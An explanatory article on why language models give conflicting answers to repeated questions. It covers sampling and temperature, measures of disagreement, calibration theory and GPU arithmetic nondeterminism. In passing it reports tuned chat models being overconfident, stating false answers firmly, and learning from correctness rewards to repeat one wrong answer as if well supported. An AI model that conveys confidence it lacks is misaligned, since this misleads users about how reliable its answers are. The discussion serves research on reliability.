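# Unstable answers from language models: how often the same question gets conflicting replies, and what that does to trust and reproducibility

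## What an unstable answer is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about contracts, symptoms, history and arithmetic. Someone who repeats a question word for word in a new conversation will usually get different phrasing, and sometimes the opposite conclusion.

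A *run* is one complete answer to one submission of a question. A *rerun*, or regeneration, submits the identical question again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) calls a model stable on a question if it reaches the same conclusion on every run, and unstable if it reaches conflicting ones. Other papers use "uncertainty", "inconsistency" or "non-determinism" for much the same thing. "Unstable" does not cover answers that change because a user reworded the question or objected to the first reply, or because the provider updated the model between runs.

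### How a model produces an answer

Models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text so far, and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the answer ends.

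In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through the arithmetic with a toy customer-service model that has only four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. To get probabilities, the software raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For the first token, that is 12.18 out of 19.13, or 63.7 percent. Just before this calculation, the software divides every score by a setting called temperature, so a low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and a high one narrows them.

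| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software then uses a random number to pick a token according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, given the same customer message each time, the toy system looks up the order in about 64 of 100 runs and escalates the case in about 20.

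A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software instead picks the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw and should give the same answer on every run. On shared servers, however, tiny numerical differences in the scores can still change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

Many users of recent models cannot ask for greedy decoding. According to Google's documentation, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* ignores any custom temperature. LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as rejecting any temperature but the default, and a developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* posted an error message listing 1 as the only accepted temperature. Studies run at temperature zero therefore use a setting that some newer models do not offer.

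### How one token can settle the conclusion

Most differences between runs are harmless. A model that opens with "Certainly" on one run and "Yes" on the next will probably reach the same conclusion. But the model predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already written, so some tokens can determine the conclusion. Suppose a model is asked who the British head of state is and begins its answer by stating the current year. The natural continuation is Queen Elizabeth if it samples "2021" and King Charles if it samples "2024".

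That example comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), which looked for such "forking tokens" in GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded. The researchers generated one answer to a question, went back to each token in it, swapped in every alternative to which the model had given at least a 5 percent probability, and sampled 30 continuations from each. One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before the 34th token, the most likely outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The 34th token was "Mia", and nearly all continuations from there ended at Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The answer went on to credit her with a film she was not in. A reader of the finished text would have seen no sign that Robin Tunney had been the more likely answer.

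The tests covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks. An abrupt shift of this kind appeared in 63 percent of answers on a letter-manipulation task, 43 percent on a broad knowledge test, and none on a simple coin-flip puzzle.

An answer can depend on a token that looks unimportant. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three school mathematics problems on which a small Llama model's answer depends on one such token. In one, the model wrote "There are 4 friends" and then a comma, and left the birthday host out of its count. With "invited" in place of the comma, it counted the host and got the right answer. The researchers forced the switch by reducing the model's preference for common tokens, but the better token already ranked second or third in the unmodified model, so ordinary random sampling could have picked it.

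There is some evidence that newer reasoning models also commit to an answer early, even though they write out a long chain of working first, which could give them time to recover from a bad early token. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the working short after each sentence and made the model answer. In three open-weight models, a single sentence typically moved the model from no firm answer to its final one. That sentence came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the working in Google's gemma-4 and 43 to 68 percent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Corrupting a fifth of the numbers in the text up to that sentence left gpt-oss-20b's answer unchanged in 61 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent when only the later text was corrupted in the same way.

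The study kept only problems on which the model's working made a clear difference, and it tracked runs individually without measuring conflicts between them. However, separate runs of gpt-oss-20b on the same problem passed through largely the same provisional answers before settling. If that holds more widely, the answers from reruns may come from a short list that the question suggests to the model.

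### Different words, same answer

Two runs that differ only in wording show *text variation*, not instability. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) measured both by running multiple-choice questions ten times each at temperature zero and counting how often all ten texts were identical and how often all ten picked the same option. In two of the tasks, GPT-4o never produced ten identical texts for any question, so comparing texts alone would not have distinguished the tasks. It picked the same option all ten times on 95.2 percent of the 250 questions about humorous misspellings of film and band names, but on only half of the college mathematics questions.

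### Three measures from the same twenty runs

Suppose researchers ask a model twenty times which of two parties should win a dispute, and it favours the first in fourteen runs and the second in six. They have three common ways to measure this inconsistency.

The *stability score* is the share of runs that give the most common answer, here 14 out of 20, or 70 percent. *LUMOS* (2026) computes it over eleven runs and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) over five. With two possible answers, the score cannot fall below 50 percent. It does not measure correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer twenty times scores 100 percent.

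The *at-least-once rate* is the share of a study's questions on which at least two runs gave conflicting answers. The example question counts, and it would still count if the split had been 19 to 1.

*Pairwise disagreement* is the probability that two runs of the question give different answers. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. Each of the 14 runs that gave one answer conflicts with each of the 6 that gave the other, so 84 of the 190 pairs conflict, or about 44 percent. This measure is the closest to ordinary experience because it is the chance that a person who asks twice gets conflicting answers.

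Similar names can refer to different measures. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses "self-consistency" for the share of pairs that agree, which would be 56 percent on these twenty runs. *Do LLMs Have Values?* uses "consistency" for the stability score, which would be 70 on the same runs.

### Which published rates can be compared

A more serious problem with the at-least-once rate is that it grows with the number of runs. Suppose a model gives the minority answer to a two-way question with a probability of 5 percent. The chance that five runs all agree is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, plus a negligible chance that all five give the minority answer. Five runs therefore detect the instability about 23 percent of the time, while twenty runs detect it about 64 percent of the time. Pairwise disagreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent, regardless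 of the number of runs.

| Runs per question | Chance of seeing a conflict at least once | Expected pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% |

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran clinical agents five times per task and, for this reason, reported both forms. For one model, 10 of the 20 tasks on which it placed any order showed a difference at least once, while 29 percent of the pairs of runs differed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's at-least-once rates for 500 legal questions come from twenty runs per question. Comparing those with the five-run clinical rates would make the legal answers look worse only because each question was asked more times.

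A high at-least-once rate also doesn't show how often a user will get conflicting answers, because that depends on how the answers to each question split. Suppose 40 percent of two-way questions are unstable at least once in twenty runs. If every one of them splits 19 to 1, a person who asks a random question twice gets a conflict 4 percent of the time. If they all split 10 to 10, the figure is 21 percent.

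*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser threshold, counting a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of ten runs agree. The model with the 5 percent minority answer would pass that test about 91 percent of the time, but would fail the strict test, which requires all ten runs to agree, 40 percent of the time.

The stability score also depends on the number of runs, and with few runs it makes a model look more stable than it is. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, its true score is 50 percent. In five runs, however, one answer must appear at least three times, so the average score is about 69 percent. With twenty runs, the average falls to about 59 percent.

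Even twenty runs give only a rough estimate for a single question. If 14 of 20 runs give the same answer, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 48 to 85 percent, which includes an even split. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives a cruder bound that assumes little beyond independent runs. At 95 percent confidence, the true share could be as much as 30 points below the observed score with twenty runs, and 61 points below with five. Two runs can only match or differ, which is why *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) treats three as the minimum. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of this uncertainty from a model's overall rate, but not from the result for any one question.

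The rate of disagreement also depends on the number of possible answers. A model that guesses at random disagrees with itself in half of all pairs of runs when there are two options, and in three quarters when there are four. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared the most common answer in two batches of 50 runs by the same model on the same questions. It changed on 40 percent of the multiple-choice science questions and on 82 percent of the open-ended competition mathematics problems. Part of that difference reflects the larger number of possible answers in mathematics, so the two rates do not show that the model is twice as fragile there.

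At-least-once rates and stability scores can be compared only between studies that use the same number of runs per question and the same threshold. Pairwise disagreement can be compared even when the number of runs differs, and anyone can calculate it for a study that publishes its counts for each question. With any of these measures, a difference can be attributed to the models only if the studies also used questions of similar difficulty, a similar number of possible answers and similar temperature settings.

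### Deciding that two answers conflict

These calculations assume that someone has already grouped the runs by answer. That is nearly trivial for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter, which is why Pinhanez and colleagues used only such tests. It is harder for real questions, which models answer in paragraphs.

Exact matching of whole texts takes little computation and no judgment, but it counts even a stray comma as a difference. Matching only the extracted answer is better, but it depends on software that can find the answer in the text. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that their software contains many hard-coded rules, so it may misread a reply in an unexpected format.

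Another option is to force a final choice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme let the model write its legal analysis, then asked it in a second request which of the two parties should prevail. This gives a clear answer every time but removes any hedging, so a run whose analysis is almost evenly balanced counts the same as one whose analysis strongly favors one party. Two runs that pick the same winner on incompatible grounds also count as agreeing. The model generates the final choice too, so this second step could tip a balanced analysis either way.

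Human raters can notice conflicts that the other methods miss, such as two replies that recommend the same drug at different doses. But twenty runs of 500 questions make 95,000 pairs of answers, too many to compare by hand, so raters must either label each answer separately or compare only a sample of pairs. Disagreements among the raters then affect the measured rate of conflict.

A second model can do the reading instead. Bigelow and colleagues had one of Google's Gemini models extract the final answers from GPT-3.5's text. But the second model's judgments can also be unstable. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) repeated 200 model verdicts on whether an evaluating model agreed with a generated answer, five times each. When the usual verdict was agreement, an average of 93.3 percent of the repeats matched it, compared with 87.6 percent when the usual verdict was disagreement. Only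 34 of the 200 verdicts were disagreements, so the gap may be partly due to chance, but less stable disagreement verdicts would be a problem for studies of instability because disagreements are what they count.

Automatic similarity scores are weaker evidence of instability. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran one 44-question form on the same research paper eight times and found an average text similarity of 0.664 between runs, rising to 0.921 for a plain factual item such as the publication reference. These scores mix differences in wording with conflicts between answers, and contradictory answers can still score as similar because "the tenant should win" and "the tenant should not win" share most of their words. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring conflict by also estimating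 whether one answer logically implies another, although a short answer may fail to imply a longer one without contradicting it.

With any method, the measured instability depends on what counts as the "same answer". Bellibatlu and colleagues treated two referrals as identical if they had the same procedure code, even when one was labelled "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and the other "Orthopedic surgery referral". Under that rule, one of the models they tested never changed the clinical content of its orders at the lower of two temperatures. If they had compared labels instead, they would have counted changes on 10 of 21 tasks.

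### Repeatability and reproducibility

*Repeatability* means getting the same result again with the same model, settings and procedure, while *reproducibility* means still getting it when the people, machines or model versions change.

Random sampling can still be repeatable. The random numbers come from an algorithm, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that two copies of a model will pick the same tokens if they start that algorithm from the same seed, on the same text and under the same computing conditions. A user of a commercial service controls few of those conditions.

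Measured stability also depends on whether the result is the overall score or the individual answers. Pinhanez and colleagues gave a small Llama model a general-knowledge test ten times at temperature 1. Its accuracy averaged 42.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the overall score was highly repeatable. Yet the model gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on only 11 percent of the questions. A researcher can therefore reproduce the score even though a person who repeats one of the other questions may well get a different answer.

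## What theory says about disagreement between runs

A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of them. The same test applies to language models. A single reply usually doesn't state a probability, but the model has a probability for each answer, which is the share of runs that produce it. A model has *generative calibration* if those shares match how often the answers are true.

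Calibration applies to a group of questions, because a single question has a fixed true answer. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and on every question it gives one answer in 70 percent of runs and the other in 30 percent. The model is calibrated on this group if the more common answer is correct for 70 of the questions and the less common one for the other 30.

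The term "calibrated language model" comes from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, who use it in a slightly different sense from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Kalai and Vempala compare how often a model generates a piece of information with how often it occurs in naturally written text. That frequency is a standard of truth only if the text contains no falsehoods. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues compare the model's answers with correct ones. They sample fifty answers to each question at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and treat the share of answers in the largest group (the stability score) as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, its most common answer is correct for 70 percent of the questions on which its confidence is 70 percent.

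### Why agreement equals accuracy for a calibrated model

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a run gives answer *i*. If the model is calibrated, *p*ᵢ is also the probability that answer *i* is true. The probability that a run gives answer *i* and is correct is therefore *p*ᵢ². Summing over all possible answers gives the probability that a run is correct, Σ*p*ᵢ².

Suppose someone runs the question twice. Both runs give answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ, so the chance that they agree on some answer is also Σ*p*ᵢ². Two runs of a calibrated model therefore agree exactly as often as one run is right, because the second run's answers follow the same frequencies as the correct answers.

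With a 70/30 split, the sum is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58 percent. The remaining 42 percent is the pairwise disagreement.

| Split of answers across runs | Two runs agree | One run is correct | Most common answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70 / 30 | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| 90 / 10 | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 46% | 46% | 60% |

Researchers first worked out this result for image classifiers. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks of the same design and compared their labels for new images. If each network mislabels 20 percent of the images, the two could disagree on between 0 and 40 percent of them, with 0 if they make identical mistakes and 40 if they have no mistakes in common. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. On a standard set of small photographs,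 networks that differed only in their random starting values had an average error of 33.7 percent and disagreed on 30.7 percent of the images. For networks also trained on different photographs, the figures were 33.6 and 34.8 percent.

The proof for two labels groups the images by the share *q* of networks that choose the first label. Within a group, two networks disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If the networks are collectively calibrated, the first label is correct for a share *q* of the group, and on those images a network errs with probability 1 − *q*. On the remaining share, 1 − *q*, it errs with probability *q*, so the total error is also 2*q*(1 − *q*).

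The equality holds for the group as a whole but can fail badly for a single question. In the 70/30 group, disagreement is 42 percent on every question. The error is 30 percent on the seventy questions whose more common answer is true and 70 percent on the thirty whose less common answer is true, which averages to 42 percent. So a person who asks one question twice can't work out from the replies how likely the answer is to be wrong.

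Jiang and colleagues note that the proof also covers a single calibrated network that samples its label from its own probabilities. A language model at temperature 1 samples its answers similarly. Jiang and colleagues also show that the gap between disagreement and error is never larger than the calibration error, measured across all possible labels.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the result follows almost directly from the definition of calibration, and that using it to estimate accuracy is circular, because checking calibration on new questions requires the correct answers, which can be used to measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 image networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, so the theoretical guarantee was weakest on the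 images where a warning would have been most useful. However, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off in their tests, which the theory does not explain.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) uses agreement between separately fine-tuned models to predict how accurately they will answer new kinds of questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses two runs of the same model. Whether the two runs match is weak evidence about any one question, but the yes-or-no results from many questions are enough to train a predictor of how often a given answer would recur, without needing the correct answers. The predictor may still misjudge how stable an answer is, and training on more unlabelled questions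 reduces this error. Stability may also differ from accuracy, and more unlabelled questions do not reduce the error this causes.

### Sampling or always giving the top answer

A model that always gave the more common answer to the 70/30 questions would be right 70 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for one that samples. Whenever the sampling model gives the less common answer, its chance of being right is 30 percent instead of 70 percent.

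*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a coin that favors heads to illustrate the conflict between predicting an outcome and conveying its probability. A model that always answers "heads" predicts the next toss as accurately as possible, but its answers don't show how biased the coin is. To show that through its output frequencies, the model would have to answer "tails" as often as the coin lands tails, which would make its predictions less accurate.

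A calibrated sampler has to contradict itself on uncertain questions, and it does so more often as uncertainty increases. A model that always gives its top answer never contradicts itself and is right at least as often. But its answers are equally consistent whether sampling would have split them 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, so this consistency can hide which questions call for caution from the user.

Temperature moves a model between these two extremes. Suppose a single token settles the answer and the model is calibrated at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so a 70/30 split between two answers becomes roughly 84/16. The more likely answer is still correct for only 70% of such questions.

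| Temperature | Runs giving the more common answer | Two runs agree | One run is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 74% | 64% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Both columns rise as the temperature falls, but agreement rises much faster. A user who lowers the temperature and sees the contradictions disappear can therefore expect somewhat better answers, but not answers that are almost certainly correct. Raising the temperature can restore calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained on human feedback looked very miscalibrated at first, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests.

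Calibration has a similar drawback when a model states facts that no rule could predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala prove that the rate of false statements of this kind is at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. If half of the facts appear only once, a calibrated model will make up about half of what it generates of this kind. The bound does not apply to arithmetic or to facts that appear many times in the training data. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the trade-off by miscalibrating models so that they concentrated probability on well-learned facts, and found that they produced fewer falsehoods.

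### Where the identity fails

The equality between agreement and accuracy depends on the model's calibration. Suppose a set of questions each has two possible answers, and the model favors one in 95 percent of runs, but that answer is correct on only 60 percent of the questions. Two runs then agree about 90 percent of the time, while a single run is correct 59 percent of the time. Such a model is *overconfident*, and its agreement overstates its accuracy.

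Nakkiran and colleagues explain why overconfidence might come from the later stages of training. A base model is trained only to predict text, and it scores worse whenever its probabilities are off. If its top answer has 70 percent of the probability but is right only 60 percent of the time, moving some probability away from that answer would improve its score, so training should tend to remove the mismatch. The argument requires that the model can in effect estimate its own spread of answers before it writes the first word. Later training instead rewards single outputs, and the surest way to maximize the reward is to put all of the probability on the highest-scoring response.

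More than 650 experiments on models from four families tested this. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including ones with under a billion parameters. Many of the models with further training were not, and most of those were overconfident. In three related versions of one Mistral model, calibration was still fairly good after fine-tuning on example answers but worsened after further training on preferences between responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on average and calibration error by 13.1 percent. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 percent. The identity is therefore least reliable for the tuned chat models that the public mostly uses.

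Runs can also disagree often when the most common answer is reliable, and the disagreement is then a poor reason to distrust that answer. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the rest, so the models were *underconfident*. If a model answers each two-choice question correctly in 60 percent of runs, two runs agree only 52 percent of the time, even though the most common answer is always right.

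Systematic errors are the most troublesome case, because a model may repeat a misconception on every run if it is widespread in the training text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that methods that look for disagreement can miss these errors. The reward used in training can also produce them. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, observe that the usual reward for correctness gives every wrong answer zero, whether the wrong answers differ or are identical. A model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer, which then looks as well supported as a correct one.

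Models can give consistent answers that are often wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected repeated runs of GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. The most common answer appeared in 89 percent of runs on average but was correct only 48 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 was unstable on just 10.6 percent of the legal questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked, yet its answers matched the court's decision only about 53 percent of the time. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Consistency* that consistency should be treated as separate from accuracy, though it may help predict it.

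Even a model that passes the usual calibration test can violate the identity, because that test covers only the top answer. Suppose a model splits its runs 60/30/10 among three answers, which are true 60, 10 and 30 percent of the time. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, but two runs agree 46 percent of the time, while a single run is correct only 42 percent of the time. The identity is even harder to satisfy on open-ended questions, because the model may never give the true answer.

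### What ten identical answers establish

If a user asks a question ten times and gets the same answer each time, conflicting answers could still make up as much as about 26 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence. Suppose each run independently has probability *q* of giving a conflicting answer. The chance that ten runs produce none is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent.

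With five identical answers the limit is 45 percent, and with twenty it is 14 percent. It takes 59 identical answers to bring the limit below 5 percent and 299 to bring it below 1 percent. For twenty runs or more, three divided by the number of runs approximates the limit well. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the model and settings stay the same. If the software returns a stored copy of its first reply, ten identical answers provide no more evidence than one.

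The calculation concerns only what the model will do on the next run, not whether its answer is true. A calibrated model that rarely gives conflicting answers is also rarely wrong, but ten runs of one question cannot show whether the model is calibrated.

### What an honest assistant should do

There is a serious case for letting an assistant contradict itself. If the evidence on a question is divided, a model whose answers divide in the same proportion represents that evidence accurately. Forcing it to give the same answer every time would hide the division without resolving it. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, has defended variation between runs as a reflection of how people actually use words. On this view, the remedy for instability is to ask several times and look at the spread.

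Most users ask only once, however, so they don't see the variation. On a 70/30 question, 70 percent of users are told flatly that one side is right, 30 percent are told just as flatly that the other side is, and none of them learn that the question was close. The variation may reflect uncertainty accurately across thousands of conversations and still mislead the person in each one. It also lowers accuracy, because sampling answers at these rates is right 58 percent of the time, while always giving the more likely answer would be right 70 percent of the time.

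*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) turns this objection into a test by comparing how decisively a model words an answer with how consistently it gives that answer when sampled again. A model may state an answer firmly if nearly every run would repeat it, but should hedge if the answer often changes. The Gemini and GPT models in the study did poorly, and prompting them to express uncertainty made them only slightly less decisive. If models met this standard, readers could learn more from a single reply about how stable the answer is, but a model could still state a false answer in the firmest terms if it gave that answer consistently.

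Wagner and Abend favor separating the answer from the uncertainty by having the assistant state the probabilities in its reply. For the 70/30 questions, it would always give the more common answer and add that it is about 70 percent sure. If that number is right, this is clearly the best of the options in theory, because the user always gets the more accurate answer and learns the probabilities from one reply instead of many reruns.

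Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, and two proposals try to change that. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. For example, if an answer has a 70 percent chance of being correct, stating 70 percent gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 100 percent gives 0.30.

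*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes changing the tests developers use to judge their models, so that the instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses three points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is above 75 percent, so a model split 70/30 between two answers should say "I don't know." If mistakes and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing never lowers the score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, after an earlier method had failed to make models behave differently for different targets.

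Even when a model repeats an answer, the confidence it states can change, for example from "70 percent" on one run to "95 percent" on the next. Yu and colleagues examined a Llama model trained with the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* and found that it gave the same answer different confidence scores on different runs. Zollo and colleagues found that the confidence reasoning models stated was only loosely related to whether they were correct, at least without special training.

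Yu and colleagues instead train the model by rewarding correct runs for agreeing with one another and wrong runs for disagreeing. This departs from generative calibration, which aims for each answer to appear as often as it is likely to be true. The training makes agreement a better guide to correctness, but someone still has to generate several answers and compare them before a user can benefit.

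## Engineering experiments on why temperature zero still gives varying answers

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but on a shared server the scores can still shift slightly from run to run. Computers round as they add, so the result depends on the order of the additions, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

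Models store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, much like scientific notation. Because sums are rounded to fit, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and rounds after every step. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds a second 4. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

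Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. The true total was zero, and every result was within a ten-quadrillionth of it.

Language models usually run in a coarser format than that. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number. BF16 keeps between two and three decimal digits, and FP16 keeps slightly more. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that 1.00012 becomes exactly 1 in both 16-bit formats. When they add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders, the totals differ in BF16 but match in FP32.

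A model does this kind of addition constantly. The score for each possible next token comes from a long chain of sums, many with thousands of terms.

### How other people's requests change the order

The graphics processors (GPUs) that do this arithmetic are most efficient when they run many calculations at once, so servers process requests from different users in batches. Requests join a batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, so its size can change from one token to the next.

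The batch size affects how the software divides up the additions. In a large batch, there is enough work for each processor core to add up whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores, and combines the results. This changes the order of addition, and so the rounding. A calculation is *batch-invariant* if its result for one request does not depend on which other requests share the batch. Many standard GPU routines lack this property, so other users' requests can change the result even though their text never enters the calculation.

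Until the post appeared, the usual explanation was thread timing. If many cores add their results to a shared total as soon as they finish, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Willison (2025), a software blogger, wrote that he had believed this "like many others". Yuan and colleagues also attributed the order to thread scheduling, and the post quotes their paper as an example of the common view.

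Thinking Machines agreed that such first-come additions would cause random differences, but pointed out that a model normally uses none when generating text. The researchers multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results matched to the last bit every time. A server that receives an identical batch will therefore compute identical scores. The scores vary because the batch does, and no individual user can see or control the batch. The same problem can arise on ordinary processors and on Google's AI chips, because it comes from how the software divides the work.

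### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A slight change in the scores affects greedy decoding only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two answers to the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent. The software took the top token both times, so the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have".

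Once two runs produce a different token, they are continuing different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then sent the same requests again at six per second so that the server had to batch them. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but once they differed, most soon had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. Because the test compared only tokens, it would not detect answers that later reached the same conclusion in different words.

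Swapping "know" for "have" or the reverse may change only the wording, but a different choice at a forking token can change the conclusion and give the user a conflicting answer.

Longer answers are more likely to vary, because every token is another chance for a near tie. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, estimate the chance that two texts of *L* tokens differ as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*, where *p* is the chance of a swap at each token. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the texts differ 9.5 percent of the time after 100 tokens, 63 percent after 1,000, and almost always after 10,000. The formula treats tokens as independent and tends to overstate the risk. In the median case, it predicted 1.5 times the measured divergence. It still helps explain why reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before answering,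 rarely produce the same text twice when the hardware changes.

### One thousand runs about Richard Feynman

In the best-known test of the batch explanation, Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The runs, each 1,000 tokens long, produced 80 distinct texts. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would differ more than 92 percent of the time.

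All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true because Queens is part of New York City, so this first split was text variation rather than instability. The post does not classify the later differences, so the experiment shows how easily wording changes at temperature zero, but not how often the facts change.

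The researchers then replaced the standard GPU routines (kernels) with batch-invariant versions. All 1,000 texts came out identical, which strongly supports their explanation.

The new kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. The hardest part was attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number of pieces at another, depending on how many cores are free. The new kernels fix the piece size at 256 tokens, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

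Batch-invariant software makes the server slower. The researchers timed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU as it generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The default software took 26 seconds and the first batch-invariant version took 55. An improved attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than the default. The researchers had not put much effort into speed, so further optimization could reduce the slowdown.

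### Number formats and hardware

Batch size is one of several conditions that can change the arithmetic. In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues tested four open-weight models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size: two types of Nvidia GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each combination in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition across the 12 settings. If greedy decoding were fully deterministic, every figure would be zero.

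| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
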